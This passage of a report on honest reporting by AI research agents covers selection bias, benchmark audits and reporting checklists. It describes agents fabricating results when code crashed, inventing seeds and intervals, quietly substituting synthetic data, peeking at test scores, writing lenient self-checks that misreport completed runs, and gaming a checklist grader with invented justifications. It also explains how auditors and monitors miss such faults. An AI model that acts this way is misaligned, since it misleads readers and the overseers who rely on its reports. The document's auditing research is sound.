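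Conferences also try to make disclosing limitations less risky for authors. ACL Rolling Review instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, and NeurIPS tells them that authors should generally be "rewarded rather than punished" for it. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, includes the same rule in its AI reviewer's prompt.

It is harder to say how to follow the rule. Lu and colleagues based their automated reviewer on the NeurIPS guidelines, and it still listed as a weakness the high computing requirements that The AI Scientist had disclosed. But they were a weakness, and ignoring them would not have helped readers. Separate marks for the quality of the study and the honesty of the report would be fairer. The two single-run papers would then get the same low mark for their evidence, and the one that disclosed the problem would get a higher mark for reporting.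 A reviewer can do this reliably only with access to the run record, since nothing in the other paper's manuscript shows that anything is missing.

Disclosure is useful even if it lowers a paper's score, because readers can then discount the claim themselves. Readers who know that a one-point gain comes from single runs can allow for chance differences between those runs, but they have no reason to if the paper reports invented confidence intervals instead.

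That defence holds only if readers see the caveat. When Jr. AI Scientist's writing agent cited newly found papers, it relied on summaries of their abstracts. An agent that works this way will repeat an overclaim from an abstract and miss any correction in the limitations section.

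## Whether the paper matches the run record

A well-formed error bar can mislead in several ways, one of which is fabrication, as when Jr. AI Scientist invented seeds and a confidence interval.

Suppose the agent in the pruning project reports a mean accuracy of 85.6 on product reviews over five seeds, with a 95% confidence interval. The reported result could look the same if the agent ran one seed and made up the other four, if it ran all five but dropped 5% of the training examples instead of the 10% stated in the paper, or if it tried ten versions of pruning, with five seeds each, and reported only the version with the highest mean.

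### How much picking the best adds

Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if every run is genuine and every version is equally good. Each score is partly luck, and the highest one was probably lucky. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best of $n$ exceeds the true mean by an average of $E_n$ standard deviations:

$$E_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

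Here $\varphi(x)$ is the normal density at $x$, and $\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ is the chance that all the other scores fall below $x$. The factor $n$ is there because any of the $n$ scores could be the highest. For three scores, the result is $3/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, or about 0.85.

| Equally good versions tried | Average excess of the best score | Chance that a 95% interval around the best score contains the true mean |
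|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations | 93% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 78% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 28% |

The last column is for an agent that knows the standard error and computes the interval correctly, but ignores the selection. The interval misses the true value if any of the $n$ versions scores more than 1.96 standard errors too high. The chance that none does is $0.975^n$. With ten versions, the interval misses 22% of the time instead of 5%, almost always because it is too high.

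Scores on product reviews had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Even if pruning did nothing, the best of ten single runs would exceed the true mean by about 1.4 points, more than the one-point gain the plan required. With five seeds for each of the ten versions, the best average would still exceed the true mean by about 0.6 points.

Real searches are usually less extreme. Versions tested on the same examples share some of their luck, and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores reduces the excess by about 30%. Versions also tend to differ in quality. If those differences are as large as the noise, the best of ten versions, each run once, will score about 2.2 noise standard deviations above the average version, and about half of that lead will be real. Picking the best version is therefore a sensible way to search, but its winning score tends to overstate how good it is. An agent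 can get a fair estimate by rerunning the winner with new seeds on test examples that weren't used to choose it.

In InnovationEval, agents submitted the best of many near-identical training runs. According to the summary by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, little of the claimed improvement remained after correcting for selection beyond what the task's rules allowed. Owen and Bye report that recent models' best efforts achieved only 15% of the gain from the technique humans had published.

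### Swapping the test scores

Ordinary projects make it hard to tell whether an AI research system picks a result for its test score, because a good method tends to score well in training, validation and testing. In September 2025, Luo and colleagues separated the three kinds of score in a controlled experiment on two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the successor to The AI Scientist.

They invented a machine learning task so that the language models could not have seen it before. Each example was a string of coloured shapes, and the model had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting it, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol". From each of 20 projects, they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on every measure. They then reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst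 test score, and so on down the list.

Each system chose among the original candidates 200 times and among the altered ones 200 times:

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist successor, original | AI Scientist successor, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

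Only the test scores had changed, so they must have influenced the choice. The 200 trials were ten repeats on each of 20 projects, so they contain less information than 200 separate projects would, but chance is still very unlikely to explain a jump from 0% to 49%. It is less clear how much this influence inflates the results of a typical paper, because test scores rarely contradict the other results so sharply.

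This happened because both systems show the test results to the language model that judges the experiments. A developer could fix it by hiding the test scores until the end.

### Subsets and synthetic data

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the systems trained on test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. No model can predict a random flip, so accuracy on the full test set should not go much above 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels.

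The successor to The AI Scientist replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or a synthetic dataset in five of its 20 runs, although its instructions included code for loading the full version. It reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four of those runs and an unremarkable score in the fifth. Agent Laboratory used a subset in one of its 20 runs and made up a dataset in another, and it recorded faster training or prototyping as the reason in its logs. Neither system trained on the test data.

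Agent Laboratory disclosed neither change in its papers, and the other system sometimes did not disclose its own. A confidence interval in such a paper could be calculated correctly but describe performance on the wrong data. Using a subset to save time is often reasonable, and disclosing it in one sentence would have solved much of the problem.

Luo and colleagues found that Agent Laboratory's choice of metric depended mostly on which one came first in the instructions, while the other system often reported a measure that nobody had asked for. They did not find that the systems deliberately chose flattering metrics. Readers can't tell arbitrary choices from selective ones without seeing the instructions and the alternatives.

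### What logs and code add

Access to logs and code raised the overall accuracy of Luo and colleagues' automated auditor from 51% to 74%, but the improvement varied by flaw. For results chosen after the fact, the auditor caught 32% of affected papers from the manuscript alone and 67% with the full record, while its false alarm rate stayed at about a quarter. For leaked test data, accuracy rose from 46% to 80%, since the leak is usually visible in the code.

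Leaked data and misused metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so the researchers planted these flaws by hand and edited the logs to match. An auditor might do better or worse on flaws that arise naturally.

False alarms would also matter more in practice. Half of the test papers for each flaw had that flaw, and even with full access, the auditor flagged 30% of the papers without it. If only one paper in ten had the flaw, about 22% of the auditor's warnings would be correct. Such warnings could help a reviewer decide where to look, but they would be a poor basis for rejecting a paper.

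### Made-up results in 2025

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. The benchmark has 201 machine learning research tasks, but this figure comes from ten, all based on ICLR 2025 workshops. In eight of the ten, Claude Code running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported results from synthetic or placeholder data. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. The researchers also picked the ten tasks for their suitability, not at random.

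According to the logs, the agent often generated plausible numbers when the code crashed or a dependency was missing, even when its instructions explicitly told it not to fabricate results. Human reviewers caught some cases from the manuscript alone. One noticed that the paper gave a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should score about 0.5. The AI judge found more cases because it could read the code.

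Chen and colleagues also ran the successor to The AI Scientist on the same ten tasks. Two AI judges looked for specific faults in the papers, and people then checked the evidence. More than half of each system's papers contained faked results, and more than half described methods that the code did not implement. People checked only the faults that the AI judges had flagged, so the true counts could be higher.

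These results concern machine learning papers, but they come from agents of early 2025. In *Into the Unknown*, which tested agents from 2026, the judge found hard-coded results presented as computed ones in only two of 135 submissions. The tasks and definitions differ too much for this to show a trend, but the 80% figure should not be used as an estimate for current systems.

### Twenty-one papers out of 135

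*Into the Unknown*, published in October 2026, mostly covers sciences other than machine learning. Ten scientists proposed follow-ups to 15 papers in fields from quantum computing and plasma physics to computational chemistry. Only three of the papers fall under scientific machine learning, though several others use neural networks. Nine agents each attempted every follow-up, starting from the original paper, code and data.

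The benchmark grades each submission with a rubric of specific questions tailored to the project. The integrity questions cover whether the work is trustworthy regardless of its result, for example whether the code implements the paper's method and whether the numbers can be traced to the logs. Other questions cover whether the submission is complete and whether it meets the scientist's standard. The agents received these requirements in advance, had no time limit, and could return to unfinished work up to five times.

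Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity check, all from three agents:

| Agent | Passed, out of 15 | Individual integrity checks passed | Papers with numbers that contradict the record | Papers with false claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 13 | 9 |
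| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 11 | 11 |

Even with only 15 papers per agent, the gap between the best and worst agents is far too large to be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for the pass rate is 45% to 92% for GPT-6 Astra and 0% to 22% for an agent with no passes. The order of the top three agents is less certain.

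The overall pass rate is low partly because a submission fails if it misses even one of about 18 checks. On average, the agents passed about 72% of the individual checks. Some failures were fairly small, such as claiming ten seeds when nine had run, or 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320. But the meaning of an error bar depends on these details.

False claims of completed work could arise without any attempt to deceive. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings, but its script launched them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked the finished experiments against the script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished, although four planned experiments had never started. The researchers found similarly lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 submissions whose records they read.

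### A second judge

GPT-6 Astra was both the highest-scoring agent and the judge. To see whether this affected the results, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same rubric. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22.

Both judges found the fewest faults in OpenAI's agents, more in Anthropic's, and the most in the open-weight models, so OpenAI's lead is unlikely to be due only to GPT-6 Astra favouring its own company's models. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference between companies was not statistically significant, and 30 submissions are too few to rule out favouritism. Nobody resolved the judges' disagreements, so it is unclear which judge was closer to what a human expert would decide. The ranking of the companies is better supported than the figure of 21 out of 135.

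### Real numbers in the wrong place

An agent can fail an integrity check without inventing data. Alfaqeeh and colleagues broke the original judgments down by type of check and found that most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work. Agents failed 52% of the checks on whether the code matched the paper and 38% of those on whether numbers were traceable, but only 1% of those for hard-coded values and 5% of those for selective reporting.

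Their hand-labelled sample supports this. Of 53 numbers without proper support, 47 (89%) appeared in the agent's files but referred to something else. The share was 81% after adjusting for how the researchers drew the sample. One agent reported a standard deviation as if it were an average error. Another credited its new method with the baseline's score. In a quantum computing paper, the reported overhead of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

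One recurring mistake is for an agent to report the result of a single seed as the average over several. The number is real, so a search of the logs will find it, but readers will think the estimate is more precise than it is.

No file recorded the other six numbers as the results the papers described. Some came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and not saved them, so the researchers did not call any of them fabricated.

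The sample left out ordinary whole numbers, though, because most are counts, labels or years. It would therefore miss a false claim to have run ten seeds. An agent can copy its accuracy figures correctly and still invent the number of runs behind them, so the finding that most unsupported numbers are misplaced doesn't conflict with the 68 submissions in which agents claimed work they had not completed.

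These labels also come from *Into the Unknown*, so they mostly describe papers in the physical and computational sciences. Any paper with many similar results could contain the same mistakes, but the 81% may not apply to machine learning.

### Reporting manipulation in machine learning projects

*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on machine learning. It tested six combinations of language model and agent software on 50 tasks: ten prediction competitions, ten mathematical optimisation problems, and 30 research projects based on papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The agents wrote reports, though not conference papers.

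An AI detector then checked for 14 types of research violation. One type, "scientific reporting manipulation", means describing real work in a way that the code, logs or results contradict. Despite the name, it doesn't have to be intentional. Describing work that the agent never did counts as result fabrication, and leaving out an unfavourable result counts as selective reporting.

The detector found 3,964 violations, with at least one in 299 of the 300 runs. Reporting manipulation was the most common type, with 1,541 cases (39%). Contribution inflation, which is close to overclaiming, accounted for another 741. The research projects averaged 17.6 violations each, compared with 7.2 for the prediction competitions and 6.0 for the mathematical problems. Roughly nine in ten violations came from machine learning tasks.

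In one prediction competition, an agent running on Qwen3.8-Max combined several image models to identify plant diseases. To test whether its choice of models was stable, it used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing random samples from its validation predictions and choosing the models again each time. In 40 samples, it chose one model 38 times (95%), another 25 times (63%) and a third 22 times (55%). The agent later added a fourth model that the test had not included, and did not repeat the test. In its report, it still described the selection as bootstrap-validated and stated that the core models had appeared in more than 90% of the samples, although only the first had.

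The bootstrap was run, and a reader who searched the files would find it. To catch the error, the reader would have to compare the percentages with the claim and notice that the final combination of models was different.

Siow and colleagues checked their detector against 60 other runs, in which 17 AI researchers had marked violations. About 87% of the detector's findings matched a violation the researchers had marked, and it found about 83% of the violations they marked. It was less reliable at categorizing violations, and only 73% of its findings matched in both substance and category. The total is therefore more trustworthy than the figure of 1,541, which depends on the categories being right.

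A rate of nearly 100% is also weak evidence of how serious the problems were, because a single misdescribed detail is enough to count. Kirgis and colleagues looked for a narrower problem. They reviewed the model calls and code behind their two machine learning papers and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. The two findings are compatible, since an agent could avoid that kind of deception and still describe parts of its work wrongly. Two runs are also too few to outweigh a result from 300.

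### Tracing a number to its run

The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for each number in the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this accepts 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers because the files contain so many results. For example, one agent reported a score of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in its files, but the closest match was a configuration setting.

They therefore built a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the results file, then repeats the comparison for slightly different numbers to see whether the real one fits better than chance. The program certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and 78 of them were correct, so a certificate is good evidence that a number comes from the right run. But it certified only about a third of the numbers that people could trace, and most of the numbers it left uncertified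 in the final test sample were fine. A missing certificate therefore mainly means that someone should check the number.

Claude Opus 5.5 traced far more of the genuine numbers than the program did from the same evidence, but it also accepted 36% of the unsupported ones, compared with 13% for the program. Running the program first and then using a language model to sort the remaining numbers for human review would combine their strengths.

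Neither method shows whether the experiment itself was sound. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, an auditing system that runs the agent's code as well as reading it. Running the code could, in principle, expose a step that never takes effect, like the "spatial correlation" step in Jr. AI Scientist's paper.

Agents could also avoid many of these errors by inserting numbers into the paper directly from clearly labelled results files, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend. This would help with copying mistakes, but an agent could still insert the result from the best of ten runs.

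Siow and colleagues used a second AI system to monitor and correct agents while they worked. The monitor pointed out violations and kept the session open at the end so that it could check the final report. In 60 pairs of runs with and without the monitor, the average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4. In eight pairs, the monitored run ended with more violations than the unmonitored one. The monitor had missed 85% of the violations that remained in those eight runs, and the agents rarely ignored or rejected the feedback they did receive.

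## Scoring reporting with checklists

Each study of AI-written papers looked for different faults, so their fault counts are hard to compare. A reporting checklist is a fixed list of questions about whether a paper states particular facts, such as how many seeds the experiments used. Graders answer the same questions for every paper, so they can compare two systems, or one system before and after a change.

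### From prompting authors to grading papers

Medical researchers used reporting checklists first, for example for randomised trials. In 2019, NeurIPS adopted a reproducibility checklist by Joelle Pineau and colleagues, along with a policy on submitting code and a community challenge to reproduce papers. A later checklist, REFORMS, is for scientists in other fields who use machine learning.

In 2021, the NeurIPS program chairs expanded the original checklist with questions on limitations, ethics and harm to society (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*). They also put the checklist in the paper template so that authors would think about the questions while they were still writing.

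The checklist's designers meant it as a reminder, which is a different use from grading papers. It can prompt a person who reads the question about error bars early enough to run more seeds, but an AI research system that fills it in after its last experiment can change only the paper's text.

The NeurIPS 2026 checklist has 16 questions. Authors answer each with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and add a justification of one or two sentences. The conference rejects papers that lack the checklist. Reviewers see the answers, which are published with the final paper. A "no" is generally not grounds for rejection.

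### The question about error bars

In 2021 the checklist had one line on statistics, on whether authors reported error bars, for instance across random seeds. Recht (2025) traces in *standard error of what now* how that line grew into a long paragraph by 2024. The current question is whether the paper reports suitable and correctly defined error bars, or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Authors should answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind the main claims.

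Papers should report the type of error bar, the source of variation, the method of calculation (such as a formula or a bootstrap), and any assumptions (such as normally distributed errors). Error bars should not extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

A good answer for the pruning project might be: "Yes. Bars show the standard deviation over five seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the data but not the test set." This tells a reader that the bars leave out variation from the choice of test set.

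A "yes" on a checklist can also mean very little. Suppose an AI system trains each model once and tests it five times. The five scores are identical, so the paper reports 84.1 ± 0.0. The result has an error bar, and the system can even describe correctly how it was calculated, but the bar doesn't show how the score might change if the model were trained again.

Another system might answer: "No. We trained each model once, because a run takes 40 hours on our only GPU." This answer is more honest and more useful. NeurIPS gives almost the same justification as its example of an acceptable "no". A grader with the run record can also check the justification, which is false if the log shows that a run took four minutes.

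Recht doubts that any of this improves papers. He accepts that it is worth knowing whether a result is stable across runs, but sees no reason to care whether someone who ran their code ten times has accounted properly for normal approximations. On a test with 15 hard questions, he would rather look at the answers. His objection is fair when a paper claims that a model can solve a certain kind of problem at all, but much weaker when it claims that one method beats another by a point, because whether that counts as a result depends on how large the chance differences are.

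The checklist touches on failed experiments only under computing resources, where authors should disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments. An author could comply by giving a total number of GPU hours, without mentioning what failed. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, written for a 2021 language-processing conference, is better for detecting selective reporting because it covers the exact number of training and evaluation runs and the criterion for choosing among settings. The 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines do, however, list "Negative Results" as a type of contribution.

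### Building a score

Every checklist question should be about the report, so that the mark for reporting stays separate from the mark for the study. For example, the checklist can include "Does the paper state how many seeds it used?", which a paper with one seed can pass, but not "Did the experiment use at least three seeds?", which is about the study.

It also helps to choose questions that can be answered from the run record, and to decide in advance what would count as an answer. Ding and colleagues do this in their checklist for research agents, which links each disclosure to the failure it guards against and the minimum acceptable evidence. Questions that nearly every paper passes, such as whether it has a limitations section, are not very useful.

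"Not applicable" needs a strict rule because it removes a question from the total. Suppose a paper passes four of eight questions and fails one, and the AI system that wrote it marks the other three "N/A". If the grader accepts those answers, the paper scores four out of five, or 80%. If the system left the information out, the score should be 50%. The NeurIPS checklist makes these cases harder to tell apart by letting "N/A" mean either "not applicable" or "not available". For scoring, missing information should count as a failure. For example, a single run has no standard deviation, but the question about error bars still applies because the system could have run more seeds.

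Decision rules tell graders what to do with borderline cases. For example, a paper might pass the error-bar question only if every result in its abstract has an interval or a measure of spread, and the text defines it and names what varied. Small changes to such rules can have large effects. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Zhaohe Dong (2026) had an AI auditor look for faults in computer programs. Adding one sentence that told it to find what the visible tests did not cover raised the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. The share of correct programs it flagged also rose, by 12.5 percentage points, although that increase could be due to chance.

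Graders then score each question at three levels:

- **Claimed:** the system answered "yes" on the checklist.
- **Shown:** the information is in the paper itself.
- **Confirmed:** the run record agrees with the paper.

A question can pass a level only if it passed the previous one. Graders should finish the second level before they open the run record, or they may credit the text with information they got from the logs.

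When scoring checklists, it is hard to separate what authors claim from what their papers show. *ReviewerGPT* (2023), an early test of whether GPT-4 could verify NeurIPS checklists, compared the model's answers with labels from one graduate student. The student labelled the papers, compared those labels with the authors' own answers, and kept the authors' answers where the student was less familiar with the details. The student also gave credit for things that the paper did not mention but the authors knew, such as code in the supplementary files. These were sensible ways to find out what the authors had done, but the resulting labels partly reflect the authors' claims rather than the contents of their papers.

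### A paper that scores 8, 5 and 3

Suppose an AI system writes a dishonest version of the pruning paper and answers "yes" to all eight questions on a checklist.

| Does the paper... | Shown in the text? | Confirmed by the run record? |
|---|---|---|
| state the success criterion set before the results? | Yes: a higher mean on at least one dataset | No: the dated plan required a gain of one point on two of three datasets |
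| state in the abstract whether the hypothesis passed? | No: the abstract gives only the gain of the best run | – |
| give the number of seeds? | Yes: five per condition | Yes: the logs show five completed runs for each |
| define its error bars? | No: it prints "± 0.9" without explanation | – |
| give the mean for both methods? | Yes: 84.1 and 84.4 on product reviews, 78.9 and 78.2 on film reviews | Yes: the output files match |
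| list every dataset and variant tried? | Yes: two datasets and one variant | No: a third dataset crashed, and the system discarded two variants |
| name a limitation and the conclusion it affects? | No: "our findings may not generalise" | – |
| state how many training examples it dropped? | Yes: 10% | Yes: the configuration file matches |

The paper scores 8 based on the system's claims, 5 based on the text and 3 based on the record. A grader with only the manuscript would miss the two most serious problems, the changed criterion and the hidden runs, because the paper's answers to both questions are clear and complete but false.

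Suppose a second system answers "yes" to six questions and "no" to two, and all six "yes" answers hold up, so its paper scores 6, 6 and 6. The first paper scores higher on the checklist answers alone, but the second scores twice as high on confirmed answers. The first paper's drop from 8 to 3 is worth reporting along with its final score, because it shows how many answers readers would have been wrong to trust.

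If the run record is missing or unreadable, the grader should write "can't tell" and report how often that happened. The judge in *Into the Unknown* had a similar third option.

An undefined error bar and a changed success criterion each lower a paper's total by one point, so the total doesn't distinguish between them. It's therefore better to publish the result for each question across all papers, with an interval. If 20 of 40 papers pass a question, the 95% interval is about 35% to 65%. Requiring a paper to pass every question is simple, but the result is very sensitive to the grader's strictness. With 18 independent questions, a grader who passes 98% of answers will pass about 70% of papers, while one who passes 95% will pass only about 40%.

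### Do two graders agree?

If two people grade the same papers and disagree about many of the answers, the score depends on who did the grading. The simplest measure is the share of answers on which they agree, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Suppose two graders each answer the same 100 questions:

| | Second grader: yes | Second grader: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader: yes** | 60 | 10 |
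| **First grader: no** | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 answers, and each says "yes" 70% of the time. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said "yes" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the questions and "no" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would have agreed 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

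Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The same 80% agreement can give a lower kappa than this. If both graders say "yes" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is −0.11. Out of 100 items, they then agree on 80 "yes" answers and no "no" answers, although the "no" answers are the ones checklist users want to find.

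Real graders have produced results close to those of the invented ones. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge regrade 30 submissions from *Into the Unknown*, the two judges agreed on 82.3% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.51. On the integrity questions alone, agreement was 81.2% but kappa was only 0.38. Repeating the same judge would not have revealed the problem, because its four attempts all agreed on 90% of the questions, and a grader can be consistently lenient.

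People did better on the narrower task of deciding whether a number in a paper came from the right result. Two people labelled 48 numbers and agreed on 93.8% of them (kappa 0.89). Kappa was 0.75 before the first person corrected four labels that broke the written rules. That person also relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, and gave the same answer only 75% of the time.

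Agreement also depends on the question. Ding and colleagues found that two coders agreed less about whether a system disclosed how it selected results than about whether it released its code. This is a problem because selection of results is one of the main things a checklist for AI research systems should measure.

An AI grader adds another source of variation. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half of them on machine learning, and asked AI reviewers to find the errors. Given the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught. So a change in a research system's score means little if the grading model also changed.

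### The NeurIPS 2024 trial

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest live test of an AI checklist grader, which offered authors an assistant based on GPT-4 before the 2024 NeurIPS deadline. For each of 15 questions, the assistant read the paper, the author's answer and the justification, then returned comments and a score. Only the authors saw the results. They made 234 submissions covering 184 different papers.

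The assistant marked every submission "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half of them on 12 or more. That might be fine for advice, but a grader that faults nearly everything can't do much to separate good reports from bad ones.

Even so, 70% of the 63 authors who answered surveys both before and after using the assistant found it useful, and 70% planned to change something. Most participants didn't answer the second survey, and those who did may have been more enthusiastic. Of 52 comments about problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 about excessive strictness. In one case, the assistant treated a thought experiment as a real experiment and flagged missing details of the setup.

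The changes were mostly to the checklist. Of the 35 responses that described a planned change, 14 mentioned better justifications for the answers and 6 mentioned more detail about experiments, data or computing. At most two mentioned standard errors. Authors who submitted the same paper twice often rewrote their justifications, and more than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Three authors changed their answer on error bars from "no" to "yes", but it is unknown whether they ran anything new.

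Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether someone could raise the scores without changing the paper. They gave the checklists to another model, GPT-4o, which rewrote only the justifications and got three rounds of feedback from the assistant. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o invented a description of the hardware for one paper and made up a placeholder web address for a code repository, and the assistant accepted both.

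An easy partial fix is to have the grader score the "shown" level from the paper alone, without the justifications, so that an invented justification can't mislead the grader. But an AI research system also writes the paper, so it could include the same invented claim in it.

### The checklists at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, the 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author, required two checklists. One was adapted from the NeurIPS checklist, and nobody has tallied the answers to its questions on statistics. In the other, Bianchi and colleagues asked authors how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. For each stage, authors chose one of four bands, from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI.

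Authors chose the highest AI band for every stage in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. The organisers take the lower share among accepted papers as a sign that better work had more human involvement. They may be right, but 14.9% is only about seven papers, so the difference could be due to chance.

The form also had space to describe problems with the AI models, and many authors filled it in. They reported that models overclaimed, treating findings as significant when the evidence was weak, and that people had to correct errors. These comments are useful because they come from people who saw the drafts, but they can't be used to estimate how often the problems occurred, since authors chose whether to write anything and how to describe the problems.

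The organisers did check references themselves, using software that searched the web for every reference in every submission. Only about 44% of submissions had no suspect references. A similar check on the number of seeds would have required the logs. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* mentions that its accepted jailbreak paper also went through a code audit.

### Item-by-item scores in 2026

The breakdown in *Into the Unknown* by Alfaqeeh and colleagues comes closest to a published third-level score, although most of the papers it covers were not about machine learning. Besides the mismatches between paper and code, agents failed 32% of the questions on disclosing what they had held fixed, 27% on following their announced method and 26% on whether they had done the work they claimed. They failed only 8% of the questions on honest baselines.

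Individual agents varied widely around these averages. GPT-6 Astra failed none of the questions on whether the code matched the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 16% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28%. The other six agents failed between 56% and 84%.

Some developers now build the checklist into the research system. *OmniScientist* (2026) runs programmed checks at the end of each stage and, if one fails, sends the agent back with the reason. The agent can't move on until it passes or runs out of steps. Every number in the draft has to match the experiment record, and if the final prose edit changes a number or a claim, the software discards the whole edit.

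Over 36 runs, two thirds of the rejections concerned the selection of results. Typically, the agent had run many analyses and the draft presented a non-significant one as a finding. Most of the other rejections were for required fields that the agent had left blank. The agent had a chance to fix these problems after each rejection, so they did not necessarily remain in the finished papers. But the rejections suggest that most questions on an honest-reporting checklist should not be about arithmetic.

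### Learning the checklist instead of the science

The main objection to scoring with checklists is that a system trained or prompted to score well will learn to satisfy the questions without necessarily improving its science. GPT-4o did this in three rounds. The seeds and confidence intervals that Jr. AI Scientist invented would have earned a "yes" for error bars at the first two levels. Recht similarly complains that NeurIPS expects authors to explain their error bars but does not require them to release their code.

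Checking the record makes cheating harder but not impossible, because the system can still cheat if it makes its files agree with the paper. In one of Zhaohe Dong's studies, software traced the numbers in scientific reports back to the results files and run logs. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their files, but none of the 25 in which the report, the results file and the log all contained the same false result. An AI auditor from a different company than the model that wrote the work flagged 23 of those 25, giving a sound reason in 21 cases.

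An AI auditor also makes mistakes, so it works best alongside a rule-based check. In a companion study on faulty datasets, a rule-based program flagged 92 of 140, the AI auditor flagged 65, and the two together flagged 112.

Rerunning the code is a stronger check than reading the logs, because an agent can type a false number into a log but can't easily get the same number from code that isn't rigged. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) tried this in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, on 36 conference papers with 133 tables and figures. Authors first filled in a checklist with instructions for reproducing their results and any known limits. An AI agent then ran the checks, and human reviewers chose 20 problems to send back to the authors. The auditor uses the checklist to decide what to test, which seems better than having authors use it to grade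 themselves.

A paper can report reproducible numbers and still draw a bad conclusion from them. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, an AI reviewer re-ran the first drafts of all five papers, reproduced the reported numbers and gave every draft 5 for verifiability. It also asked for major revisions to four of them, mostly because of how they interpreted the results. One of the four, the wetlands paper, would have received full marks on a checklist that covered only reproducibility, even though its abstract did not follow the agent's own rule for deciding what counted as a gain.

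A system might also get right only what graders usually check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues noticed a possible mild case. The judge in *Into the Unknown* had only two or three questions per paper on whether numbers were traceable, and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well on them as GPT-5.6 Sol. But when software tried to trace all the numbers, it could certify 14% of Opus 5.5's and 63% of Sol's. The judge may have looked mainly at headline numbers, which Opus 5.5 reported correctly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because the software fails to certify many good numbers and they had no hand-labelled sample for Opus 5.5.

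If graders choose at random what to check, after the paper is finished, the system that wrote it can prepare only by getting most of its numbers right. Suppose one number in ten is wrong but the headline results are right. Checking only the headline results would find no errors, while checking 20 random numbers would find at least one about 88% of the time.

Reporting scores don't measure whether the research was worth doing. A trivial study can and should score eight out of eight at every level if it is fully reported. This limitation is a good reason not to use a reporting score as a measure of scientific quality, or to train a system on it alone, but a weaker reason to avoid scoring reporting at all.

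### Preregistration by AI systems

Several of the hardest checklist questions are about what the system planned before it saw the results. Preregistering a study means publishing or locking away the hypothesis, success criterion and planned analysis before running the experiment. This gives graders the dated plan they need to spot a changed criterion.

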